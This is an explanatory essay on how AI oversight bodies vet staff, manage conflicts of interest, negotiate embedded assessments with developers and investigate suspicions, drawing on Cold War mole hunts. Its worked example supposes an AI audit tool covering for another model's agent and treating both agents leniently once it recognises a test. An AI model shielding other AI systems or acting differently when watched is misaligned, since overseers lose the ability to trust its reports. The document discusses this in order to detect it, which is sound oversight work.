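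METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use huge numbers of tokens and produce many odd error messages. The credits were also free, so no bill arrived, and the key had no spending limit. METR does not say that the researcher was avoiding a rule, and it later clarified its policy on keeping keys outside its systems. It also set up a security review that gives researchers a safe way to put apps online. A ban alone might have led some of them to hide their apps.

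Secrecy can also prevent auditors from checking one another's work. METR has six levels of confidentiality. It gives each non-public model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating that model can see what it writes, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code. METR warns staff that saying they don't have access to one model can reveal which ones they do have. These rules protect developers' secrets and limit what a disloyal employee could steal, but they also reduce the number of colleagues who could spot a mistake.

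An oversight body can keep most of this protection if it gives one experienced person from outside each project full access to the records. It can also share its methods and error rates with all its staff, as METR does with much of its methodology. Contracts with developers should allow a second evaluator to see the evidence when the first has doubts. Outsiders can find problems that insiders miss. During the attacks of May 2026, METR took its faulty database service offline, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher found the flaw, and METR paid a reward.

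## Vetting staff and managing conflicts of interest

An oversight body that isolates its tools still depends on the staff who set the permissions, choose the samples and sign the report. One of them may distort an audit because they secretly work for someone else, have something to gain from the result, or trust a favourite tool or theory too much. An organisation that treats all three as disloyalty will overlook most conflicts of interest and alienate honest colleagues.

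### Disloyalty, divided interests and over-attachment

Disclosure forms alone won't stop a disloyal employee from stealing, sabotaging or spying, because the employee can lie on them. The organisation also has to limit what any employee can do alone, and review records that the employee can't alter.

Conflicts of interest are usually legal and often easy to see. An assessor may own shares in a developer, hope for a job there, or need its permission to carry out the next audit. Even an honest assessor in this position can give the developer too much benefit of the doubt. A background check does little to prevent this, because the assessor has nothing to hide. The assessor should declare the interest and either give it up or leave the work to a colleague.

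Over-attachment can arise without an outside party. An auditor who has spent a year building a transcript reader will tend to believe its results, much as Angleton believed Golitsyn. Blind re-performance and seeded tests can correct this bias without anyone questioning the auditor's motives. For example, Transluce will be able to use some of its own tools in a pilot assessment at OpenAI. Transluce knows these tools better than anyone, but people who did not build them should measure how often they are wrong.

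An assessor who deletes a passage that is awkward for the developer may be working for that developer, hoping for a job there, or convinced that the passage is wrong. A manager can restore the passage and have a second person check it before anyone knows why it was deleted.

### What recent insider cases involved

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's allegations. OpenAI concluded that someone had hidden the recorder in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. Cameras had recorded an engineer near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to enter it. On 5 October he allegedly went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day,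 security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, his identity card and a similar recorder. He had also allegedly used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms and their capacities and calendars.

The authorities arrested the engineer on 9 October and charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He later pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news outlet Ifeng reported in November 2026. Officials say he aimed to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had gained access to its model weights, the files that make up a model (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room*, 2026). No trial has tested the allegations. The evidence prosecutors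 describe concerns what the engineer did in the building, so a check at hiring could not have found it.

According to prosecutors quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, Google engineer Linwei Ding transferred more than 14,000 files to a personal account in the year from May 2022. He evaded Google's monitoring by copying text and diagrams into the notes app on his work laptop and exporting them from there. Meanwhile, he became chief technology officer of a Chinese company and then co-founded another. The scheme began to fail in December 2023, after he gave a public presentation at a conference in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

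Conflict-of-interest rules are mainly meant to guide honest people, but they can also help to catch disloyal ones. Ding could have lied on a form that asked about outside jobs, but an executive post at another company is easier to discover than a few pasted paragraphs, and much harder to explain once an employee has denied having one.

Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets* reports that a grand jury has also indicted three engineers accused of taking trade secrets from Google and another company. One of the engineers has pleaded not guilty. All these cases concern developers' employees who allegedly took information. None involves an auditor changing a finding, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

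### What institutes and developers check

Staff at Britain's AISI are civil servants. According to its job advertisements, recruits must pass a criminal record check and meet the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which covers identity, the right to work and recent employment. AISI strongly prefers people who could also pass the more thorough counter-terrorist check, and some posts require a higher clearance. For one year after leaving, or two years for the most senior, civil servants may need permission to take certain outside jobs.

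CAISI's employees work for the US federal government, where conflicts of interest can be a crime. Federal law bars officials from working on a matter in which they, their spouse or a company they are negotiating a job with has a financial interest. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific case they handled, although the law generally allows them to join the company. These rules cover shares and future jobs, which a security clearance may reveal little about.

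Rules for individual staff can't remove a conflict of interest that the whole institution has. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, point out that every American body able to evaluate the leading models belongs to the executive branch. The Commerce Department houses CAISI and also controls export licences for the chips that developers need. In 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers. Government evaluators have good reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for one that favours the administration.

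Dillingham and his co-authors want Congress to set up a technical team outside the executive branch. They base their argument on the incentives involved and on past government pressure on social media companies, but give no example of an administration asking a developer for a secretly loyal model. Their argument is enough to justify a second evaluator with a different employer, but not to presume that CAISI's results are biased.

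METR, an independent evaluator, runs background and reference checks when it hires. It also trains each new employee individually, with mock questioning to practise protecting confidential information in conversation. The training is a sensible precaution because assessors and developers' staff often know one another, and most leaks do not involve a spy.

Developers have disclosed some controls on their own staff. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for its most capable model in May 2025, it announced that nobody could access the model's weights without a second person's authorisation. But the security standard it applied did not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders, including employees with continuing access to the systems that process the weights. Auditors should therefore ask which insiders a developer's insider-risk programme is meant to stop.

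### The terms for embedded assessors

Embedded assessors need the developer's trust to handle its secrets and the public's trust that they will remain independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with access close to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

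A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each agreement has its own scope, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
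| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks |
| Payment | None, but Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within categories set in advance, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
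| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Transluce controls the text, but cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Requests for more access | Anthropic controls access | OpenAI decides, and Transluce will report what it refused |

Anthropic's terms give the assessors more access, but both companies keep control of what counts as confidential. For example, Anthropic described its redactions to METR's autumn assessment of AI-assisted research at the company as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Readers can learn that evidence is missing without being able to judge how much it matters.

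Transluce will give a complete version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee can compare it with the public report. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. These arrangements are a safeguard if the committee reads both versions and is willing to object. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so a regulator or a second evaluator would be a stronger check.

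Apollo Research's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), contain a different restriction. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule reduces the risk of publishing one employee's mistake. But managers are least likely to confirm a complaint about themselves, so an assessor should ask early for documents that could support such a complaint.

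A developer can also influence a report by delaying it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. OpenAI's November terms also let it request delays. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but other findings need no such delay. Software security researchers often allow 90 days, and a similar limit in the contract would stop a developer from blocking publication indefinitely.

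Transluce employees also need OpenAI's approval to work on its premises, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want some say over who enters its offices, but OpenAI might use this power to exclude a persistent critic. An evaluator can guard against that by requiring written reasons for each refusal and publishing the number of refusals.

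Critics say OpenAI has not kept the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to that, and researchers told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell far short of the promise. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Apollo has already used that right to state that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it, as reported in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

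The most basic problem is that the developer can usually end the arrangement. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Anthropic has compared the METR team with resident bank examiners, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Until a law gives assessors similar protection, a contract could at least require notice and a public explanation if the developer ends access early. Gyges goes too far in concluding that the arrangement is worthless, since METR was willing to disclose how heavily Anthropic had redacted its report.

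### Payment, free computing and the next job

METR refuses payment for its assessments but accepts free tokens, including about $400,000 worth for the Hugging Face inquiry. Fees pay salaries, so an evaluator that loses a client may have to dismiss staff. Tokens can only be used to run models, so staff cannot take them as income. But an evaluator that cannot afford to buy its own tokens still depends on the developer's goodwill, and a very large donation may determine which questions it can investigate.

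An evaluator can disclose its dependence on a donor by publishing the market value of what it receives and the conditions attached. It can also keep a reserve to repeat its decisive checks without relying on the donor, and this reserve may be much smaller than the gift. For example, an evaluator that accepts $400,000 in tokens but could repeat those checks for $20,000 needs a reserve of only $20,000.

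Disclosure has to cover more than payment, as the case of Goodfire shows. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that might receive another offer still has a financial interest in staying on good terms with the possible buyer. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks more like contract work than independent assessment, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

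Shares are simpler to deal with. An assessor with $200,000 of stock in a developer would lose $10,000 if a critical report lowered the price by 5 per cent. Anthropic's policy is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they are evaluating. An oversight body should apply the same rule to assessors' spouses and to the managers who can change a report.

Personal relationships need more judgement. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally have to withdraw. AI safety is a small field, and a ban on friendship would exclude many of the people who understand the models. But assessors can reasonably declare close relationships and stay out of work that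 would affect a partner, housemate or close friend.

Brundage and colleagues propose remedies for the whole auditing profession. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. People who moved between developers and auditors would face a cooling-off period. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine, and for a public body to set standards and discipline auditors. One possible payment model is a levy on developers, with a regulator choosing the auditor. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

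Older professions offer some guidance on how long a cooling-off period should last. In the United States, a senior bank examiner who had main responsibility for a bank for at least two months of their final year may not accept pay from that bank for a year after leaving. American law also bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on that company's audit while at the firm within the previous year.

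A similar one-year rule would be a reasonable start for AI assessors, but it could leave fewer people to assess some developers. If five of an oversight body's 12 assessors left the same developer within the past year, only seven could assess that developer, and they may know its systems less well. The five could still work on other developers' models and explain technical details to the team, as long as they do not write or approve findings about their former employer. An assessor who starts serious job talks with a developer should stop assessing it immediately, since much of the temptation comes before the move. If the oversight body also wants a year's gap before its former staff join that developer, it should consider paying for part of the gap so that the job is not limited to people with savings.

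### Why origin and opinion are poor evidence

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to counter economic espionage connected with China. In *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (2021), Guo, Aloe and Hao of MIT Technology Review traced 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, though a programme aimed at China would naturally involve many people with Chinese connections. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants, a share likely to rise because many cases were still open. Only a quarter of the cases included a charge under the main economic espionage law, and a large part of the programme concerned matters such as undisclosed academic ties, which are much closer to a conflict of interest than to spying.

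The initiative affected many people whom nobody had accused. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers, 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 per cent of those who had received federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them. These figures may exaggerate the fear, because people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. But affiliations on scientific papers also showed that growing numbers of Chinese-origin scientists were leaving the United States for China. The initiative was meant to protect American expertise from China, but it may have helped to send some of that expertise there.

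When the Justice Department ended the programme, the official in charge reported finding no evidence that prosecutors had acted out of bias, but accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful impression. The CIA made a cruder version of this mistake when Golitsyn picked Peter Karlow from a list of Slavic names.

Profiling would perform badly even if disloyalty were somewhat more common in one group. A hypothetical organisation has 10,000 employees, ten of them disloyal. Two thousand employees come from a particular country, including four of the disloyal ones, so members of this group are more than twice as likely to be disloyal as other employees. If the organisation investigated only this group, it would still suspect 1,996 loyal people to find four disloyal ones, and would miss the other six.

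A rule can affect some nationalities more than others without being profiling. British security clearance normally requires several years of residence, because investigators need local records to check. This excludes many recent arrivals for a reason unrelated to their loyalty, and an oversight body can often give them work that does not need clearance. The Justice Department put the OpenAI engineer's nationality first in the title of its announcement, but the alleged recorders, camera footage and bag would be just as incriminating whatever his nationality.

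Someone's opinion of AI is also very weak evidence of disloyalty. Many people join oversight bodies because they are afraid of AI, and many others because they find it fascinating and use it every day. Suppose that half of loyal employees are hostile to AI companies, compared with 60 per cent of disloyal ones. Learning that a colleague is hostile would then raise the chance that they are disloyal from, say, 1 in 1,000 to about 1.2 in 1,000. Even that small increase depends on disloyal people expressing their real opinions, which a competent spy would avoid. Hanssen was known at the FBI as a fervent anti-communist while he was spying for Moscow.

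If investigators treat opinions as evidence of influence, they can suspect anyone. They can interpret enthusiasm for a model as a sign that its developer has won the assessor over, and criticism as a sign that a competitor has. Staff will then probably hide their views, and colleagues will lose the chance to challenge those views.

Strong opinions can still distort an assessor's work, but an oversight body can measure this directly. If one assessor misses 15 of 60 planted faults while colleagues miss about five, that assessor needs help or a different task, whatever their views on AI. Teams can also include people who disagree about how dangerous the models are, so that each finding is checked by someone inclined to doubt it.

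### Checks that match the role

A small oversight body can apply a few basic checks to everyone and add others for people who could do more damage. It does not need to vet every employee the way an intelligence service would.

| Role | Before starting | Interests | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, including managers | Identity, references and work history | Yearly declaration of relevant shares, outside work and close relationships | Quarterly review of access records |
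| Assessors and people who sign findings | Basic checks, plus a discussion of past employers | No shares in the developers they assess, and a year away from a former employer's cases | A second person repeats the most important steps |
| Staff who hold developers' secrets or seeded answers | Government clearance, where available | Same rules as assessors | Two people approve any export |
| System administrators | Government clearance, where available | Yearly declaration, with follow-up questions | Two people approve changes to logs, and someone outside the team reviews their access |
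| Embedded assessors | The developer may object, with written reasons | Same rules as assessors, plus disclosure of job offers | A colleague outside the developer reviews findings |

The review of access records should include the director and the reviewer, whose records someone else should check. The reviewer looks for unusual copying, files unrelated to a person's projects, and searches like those the FBI failed to notice in Hanssen's case. If the review takes an hour per person each quarter, an organisation with 60 staff will spend 240 hours a year on it, or about six weeks of one person's time. Most odd entries will have an innocent explanation, so the reviewer should begin by asking the person about them. Routine polygraph screening would be a poor addition because it would produce far too many false alarms.

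Two-person approval suits the few acts that could do serious or irreversible harm, such as exporting data about an unreleased model, deleting logs or changing the answers to a seeded test. If one employee in 100 would misuse this power and the system picks the second approver at random, the chance that both people would misuse it is about 1 in 10,000. In practice the protection is weaker, because a busy colleague may approve without looking. Managers should therefore keep the list short and never let the person making the request choose the approver.

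Rotation mainly helps with over-attachment and loyalties that grow gradually. An embedded assessor who eats lunch with a developer's staff for years may come to see problems as they do. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to change after five years. AI assessors may need to rotate sooner, perhaps after two years, because a small team working inside a developer has fewer outside colleagues to correct it. The oversight body can stagger the changes so that some assessors who understand the developer's systems always remain.

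Staff also need a confidential way to raise concerns with someone other than their manager, and an outside contact for concerns about the director. At the FBI, nobody connected a colleague's early warning about Leandro Aragoncillo with what emerged later. Whoever receives a concern should therefore log it centrally, compare it with earlier reports and reply by a fixed date. Staff should describe what they saw, such as a colleague copying files from another project, and not speculate about the colleague's background or beliefs.

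Good management may prevent some cases. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Carnegie Mellon University found that organisations whose employees felt supported tended to have fewer insider incidents. The study was exploratory, and causation may partly run the other way, since an incident can lead managers to treat everyone more harshly. But supportive management costs little and has other benefits. Managers can handle grievances fairly, explain why security checks are necessary and offer confidential help with money problems. Debt was one reason Hanssen returned to spying in 1999.

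## Investigating a suspicion and closing the case

Once staff have logged a concern, an oversight body needs rules for opening an inquiry into whether it is justified, and for ending that inquiry. The security officer who heard the warning about Leandro Aragoncillo never really began investigating, while the CIA continued its mole hunt for years after the FBI had withdrawn.

Suppose an assessor checks 12 of an audit tool's summaries against the original transcripts and finds that seven describe an agent's misconduct too mildly. The tool and the agent come from the same model family. The tool may be lenient towards all agents, biased towards its own family or, conceivably, trying to protect this agent.

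### The first days

The assessor should write a note the same day, giving the tool's version, the 12 transcripts and the wording that seems too mild. The note should record only what the assessor saw, as it would for a concern about a colleague. If it suggests that the tool is covering for the agent, everyone who opens the file will read it with that theory in mind.

Someone then preserves the evidence before anyone rewrites the tool's instructions or contacts its vendor. They copy the transcripts, summaries, instructions and settings, and compute a hash of each file. Tests on an online service should start within days, before the vendor changes the model. If the concern is about a person, an administrator stops the automatic deletion of access logs and tells as few people as possible. Keeping the investigation quiet protects the person's reputation if they are innocent and gives them less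 chance to destroy records if they are guilty.

Next, the investigators list the possible explanations, including mundane ones such as a badly worded instruction, and write down what each predicts. The CIA officer Richards Heuer described a method for this, called analysis of competing hypotheses, in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999). The analyst draws a grid with the explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, then works across each row, judging how well that piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits them all equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them, even if it looks damning when compared with only one. Heuer wanted analysts to try to disprove explanations and to prefer the one with the least evidence against it.

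The investigators can then look for the easiest test that distinguishes between the explanations. In the example, they reword the tool's instructions and rerun the 12 summaries, which takes an hour. The new summaries are just as mild, so the wording is probably not the cause.

### Five ways to judge a doubtful source

Heuer had worked with colleagues who could not agree on a test. In 1975 he was working in CIA operations and, according to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, feared that his position in the affair over the defector Yuri Nosenko would block his promotion. He considered leaving for a doctorate until a neighbour at the agency suggested that he join a group developing methods of analysis. In *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987), he compared five approaches that analysts had taken to the case.

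| Approach | What the analyst asks | Nosenko's case | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Does the other side have a reason to deceive us? | The KGB might have wanted to protect moles | An imaginative analyst can nearly always find a reason |
| Anomalies | Does the story contain gaps and contradictions? | He lied about his rank | Honest sources also lie, forget and exaggerate |
| Litmus test | Does the story match a source we know to be sound? | Angleton's group compared him with Golitsyn | A bad standard spoils every comparison |
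| Cost accounting | Would the other side give away this much to deceive us? | He exposed a spy in the British Admiralty | The other side may value the information less than we do |
| Prediction | What should happen later if the source is false? | Believers expected to find KGB moles and found none | Answers can take years, and believers can revise a vague prediction |

Heuer concluded that Nosenko was genuine and that a full analysis needs all five approaches. An analyst who looks only for anomalies, for instance, will find some in almost any long interrogation and cannot tell how many a genuine defector would produce.

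Prediction is the most useful approach with an AI tool, because auditors can often run the decisive test the same afternoon. The litmus test also works well if the standard is a planted fault or a careful human reading. Another model from the same family would be a poor standard for much the same reason Golitsyn was. To judge anomalies, auditors need to know how often the tool makes similar mistakes when its own family is not involved. In METR's inquiry, Sol made several mistakes that helped nobody, so one odd result from such a tool is weak evidence of favouritism.

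Motive is much less helpful, because a tool can favour models from its own family without aiming to, and nobody can reliably establish a model's aims. Investigators also learn little from considering what a tool gives up by reporting a fault, since it gives up nothing obvious. A tool that aimed to protect its family could report dozens of minor faults to win the auditors' trust. But if it volunteered a serious fault that nobody else was likely to find, that would be some evidence against deliberate shielding.

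### Comparing three explanations

The investigators in the example have three explanations left. From experience with similar tools, they think there is a 90 per cent chance that the tool is lenient towards every model, a 9 per cent chance that it unintentionally favours its own family, and a 1 per cent chance that it is deliberately shielding the agent. These figures, like the others in the example, are assumptions.

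Asking the same model for a second opinion would be quick but almost useless, because a generally lenient model, a biased one and a deceptive one would all probably describe the misconduct mildly again. If each would do so 90 per cent of the time, another mild summary leaves the estimates unchanged at 90, 9 and 1 per cent.

A better test is to compare how the tool treats another vendor's agent. The investigators choose 40 excerpts from each agent, matched for the type of misconduct. People who have not seen the tool's summaries rate how serious each excerpt is, and then the tool rates the same excerpts in new conversations. At the reading speed assumed earlier for blind samples, one person needs about 27 hours to read 80 excerpts of 5,000 words each. If the tool's ratings are lower than the human ratings by about the same amount for both agents, it is equally lenient towards both.

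General leniency predicts this result, but chance could produce a gap in a sample of only 40, so the investigators put the result's probability under that explanation at 0.8 rather than 1. A modest bias could also go unnoticed in a sample that small, so they put the probability of equal leniency at 0.2 under each of the other explanations. To get the new estimates, they multiply each starting estimate by the matching probability and divide by the sum of these products, 0.74.

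| Explanation | Starting estimate | Probability of equal leniency | Product | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General leniency | 90% | 0.8 | 0.720 | 97.3% |
| Unintended favour | 9% | 0.2 | 0.018 | 2.4% |
| Deliberate shielding | 1% | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.3% |

If the tool had been clearly milder towards its own family, the estimates would have moved to about 69, 28 and 3 per cent. Because that result would have raised the investigators' suspicion, they can fairly let the actual result lower it.

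Neither result helps distinguish deliberate shielding from unintended favour, so deliberate shielding remains one-ninth as likely. The investigators would need a test on which the two differ, such as telling the tool in half the cases that its summary is only for practice. A tool that is deliberately shielding might do so less when it believes the summary won't be used, while an unintended bias should stay about the same.

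A tool that is deliberately shielding an agent might also recognise the comparison and treat both agents leniently to avoid discovery. If the probability of equal leniency under deliberate shielding is 0.8 instead of 0.2, the chance of shielding stays at about 1 per cent. The test still makes unintended favour less likely, but it provides no reassurance about a tool that can recognise the test. To check for such a tool, auditors have to rely on people reading a random sample of the original transcripts.

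Colleagues may also disagree about the starting estimates. A more suspicious colleague might begin at 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and after the same result would still put the chance of favouritism of either kind at 14 per cent. A second comparison with fresh excerpts and the same outcome would cut that to 4 per cent. Colleagues do not have to settle their original disagreement if they can agree on what the next result would mean.

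### Acting on the result and setting a date

The investigators should match their response to the current estimate of how likely favouritism is. Under the illustrative costs used earlier, a 10 per cent chance justifies holding back the affected finding but not suspending the tool. When the comparison lowers the estimate to 2.7 per cent, they can release the finding after a person has read the records behind it. If the comparison had instead raised the estimate to 31 per cent, suspending the tool would have been justified.

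The team also has to correct the summaries, because the tool most likely understates everyone's misconduct, and closing the favouritism case doesn't fix that. The team could give the tool stricter instructions, test it again and recheck any earlier finding that relied on its description of how serious something was.

Every inquiry needs an end date, set when it opens. Ten working days would be reasonable for a tool and 30 for a person, since people need time to answer. On that date, the decision-maker can extend the inquiry only for a named test that could change what the body does. Without that rule, an open inquiry becomes a verdict in itself, as it did for the CIA officers who waited years for someone to resolve their polygraph results.

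The final record should give the explanations considered, the tests and their results, the decision, who made it, any dissent and what would justify reopening the case. It should also show what the investigators knew at each stage. When John Hart reviewed the Nosenko affair for the CIA, he first planned to leave out the officers' names, because hindsight might make their judgement look worse than it was. He changed his mind because individuals, not the agency as a whole, had made the decisions. A dated record lets reviewers hold people responsible without expecting them to have known what came out later.

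### Limits on the investigators

Peter Wright, a long-serving mole-hunter at MI5, Britain's domestic security service, became convinced from old files and failed cases that the service had a Soviet agent near the top. According to The New York Review of Books, he then chaired the committee that looked for the agent. He came to suspect Roger Hollis, who had run MI5 from 1956 to 1965. *Retired Spy Claims Cover-Up in British Service* reports that Wright said on television that four inquiries had left him "99 percent certain" of Hollis's guilt.

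Wright knew the files well, and an inquiry that ignored someone like him could miss something important. But an accuser can give evidence, suggest tests and comment on the result without deciding the case. When the suspicion is about an AI tool, neither the assessor who raised it nor the person who built the tool should decide the case. A small oversight body may have to borrow someone from another body to decide.

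Someone should also have the job of arguing the other side. Several FBI managers doubted the case against Brian Kelley, but nobody was assigned to argue for his innocence. That person needs the same records as the investigators and enough time to look for evidence independently. In a case about a tool, they might find that another vendor's model describes the same transcripts just as mildly.

When a case goes to an outside decision-maker, the file must include the weaknesses of the case. The FBI left these out when it sent its report on Kelley to prosecutors. One page could list the tests that failed or were never run, the evidence that fits an innocent explanation, and the names of colleagues who disagree. The person arguing the other side should write that page, and the lead investigator should not be able to edit it.

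Anyone working on the inquiry should be able to write directly to the decision-maker. Leonard McCoy had to go over his superior's head to get the Nosenko case reviewed, and a less determined officer might have given up after the first rejection. Writing directly is less likely to look like disloyalty if the rules allow it. Before closing the case, the decision-maker should answer each dissent in writing, even if only briefly.

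The head of investigations should change every few years, and a case that runs past its deadline should go to a new lead investigator. The newcomer will need time to learn the details, so one member of the original team can stay to explain them. Heads who expect to hand over their files have a practical reason to write down their reasoning, which Angleton's staff never did in full.

### Roger Hollis and the proof of innocence

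The British government investigated Hollis after he retired. The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, explained the case to the House of Commons on 26 March 1981, the day a book by the journalist Chapman Pincher made the accusation public. Leads had suggested that a Russian agent held a fairly senior post in British counterintelligence in the last year of the Second World War. Hollis fitted some of them, but none pointed only to him, and each could equally have referred to Kim Philby or to Anthony Blunt, a wartime MI5 officer who had also spied for Moscow.

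The explanation removes most of the leads' value as evidence against Hollis. Before the authorities knew about Philby and Blunt, signs of a senior agent were a good reason to examine everyone who fitted. But since both men were spies, the same signs would exist whether or not Hollis was a third, so they give little indication of whether he was, although they do not rule it out.

The investigators found nothing to incriminate Hollis and concluded that he had not been an agent. Thatcher admitted that they had not conclusively proved his innocence, adding that "it is very often impossible to prove innocence". A few of those involved disagreed with the conclusion, so in July 1974, several months after Hollis died, the government asked Lord Trend, a former head of the Cabinet Office, to review the case.

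Trend had to judge whether the investigators had done their work properly and thoroughly, and whether their conclusions were justified. An outsider can answer both questions without proving that someone never spied. He spent a year reading the files and interviewing people, including two who wanted the case reopened. He found the work exhaustive and objective, saw no cover-up, and agreed that Hollis had not been an agent.

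His review was not ideal, because Trend had spent his career in government and was judging material that MI5 and other officials had assembled. The government also kept his conclusions secret, which allowed Pincher to report that Trend had named Hollis as the most likely suspect. Thatcher told Parliament that Trend had not, but readers could not check. A public summary in 1975 would have been more convincing than her denial six years later.

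The statement did not end the argument either. A file that the No.10 Policy Unit sent to Thatcher, released in 2023, concerns a letter in which Pincher alleged that senior civil servants had colluded to discredit his case. In 2015 the Institute of World Politics, a graduate school in Washington, used the Hollis affair to teach argument mapping, in which people draw the links between claims and evidence. It described the evidence as largely circumstantial and the accusations as unresolved. Closing the case therefore could not depend on everyone agreeing.

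A more workable standard is to close the case when the investigators have run the tests that could have changed the decision, an outsider has checked their work, and the evidence does not justify action. The record should then state what would reopen the case. A new document, a new witness or a flaw in an earlier test should be enough, but a more forceful version of the old argument should not. An investigator who is 99 per cent certain of the suspicion will find this frustrating, and may be right. But if certainty alone could reopen an inquiry, the most suspicious person in the organisation could keep everyone else under suspicion for as long as they liked.

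The wording of a closing statement also matters. "We found no evidence that Hollis was an agent, and we conclude that he was not" makes the limits of proof clear and still gives an answer. "Not proven" or "no action at this time" would leave a living employee under suspicion indefinitely. An inquiry into a person should end either with a finding that the evidence supports or with full reinstatement.

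British practice was sometimes harsher. Thatcher said there had been good reasons to suspect a few other people, and that they had to resign or move to work without access to secrets, even though the evidence would not support charges. A move on the same pay is defensible when the suspicion is strong and the secrets are important, because the employer can reverse it. A forced resignation is very hard to undo, as the CIA discovered with Peter Karlow, so an employer should not force someone out because it has failed to resolve a doubt about them.

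Thatcher refused to say which of Pincher's other allegations were false, because her silence about the rest would have suggested they were true. An oversight body has the same problem if it publicly clears some employees and not others. It can avoid this by applying one rule to everyone, such as publishing a clearance only when the suspicion is already public and the person agrees.

She also ordered a review of security procedures across the public service, the first independent one in 20 years. Hansard records that the Security Commission had finished it by May 1982. Procedures can be weak whether or not a suspect is guilty, so an oversight body can fix them without waiting for a verdict or blaming anyone.

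### Canada's wrong suspect

The Canadian case shows what can happen when an employer neither clears a suspect nor charges him. Leslie James Bennett, whom Golitsyn had wrongly picked out, led counterintelligence against the Soviets in Ottawa for the security service of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). As McIntosh (2004) recounts in *Falsely accused as KGB mole, RCMP spy dies in Australia*, five investigators questioned him for five days in a hotel in the spring of 1972, after a two-year inquiry. They had no evidence against him. His health failed, the service gave him a medical discharge, and news of the secret inquiry leaked. His marriage collapsed, and former colleagues' hints that he was a mole damaged his later career.

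The real mole was Gilles Brunet, a field officer whom the RCMP dismissed in 1973 over his connection with someone who allegedly had underworld links. *Inside the CSIS probe that identified a Canadian mole who spied for Moscow* (2021), by The Canadian Press, describes the search that found him, using records that Canada's present intelligence service, CSIS, released after a six-year dispute. The search began with a tip in August 1982. Investigators went through operational files from 1967 to 1973 and hundreds of personnel files without finding a lead. Once they concentrated on Brunet, they noticed that no Soviet case he knew about had succeeded, and that each operation they could document had failed as soon as he learned of it.

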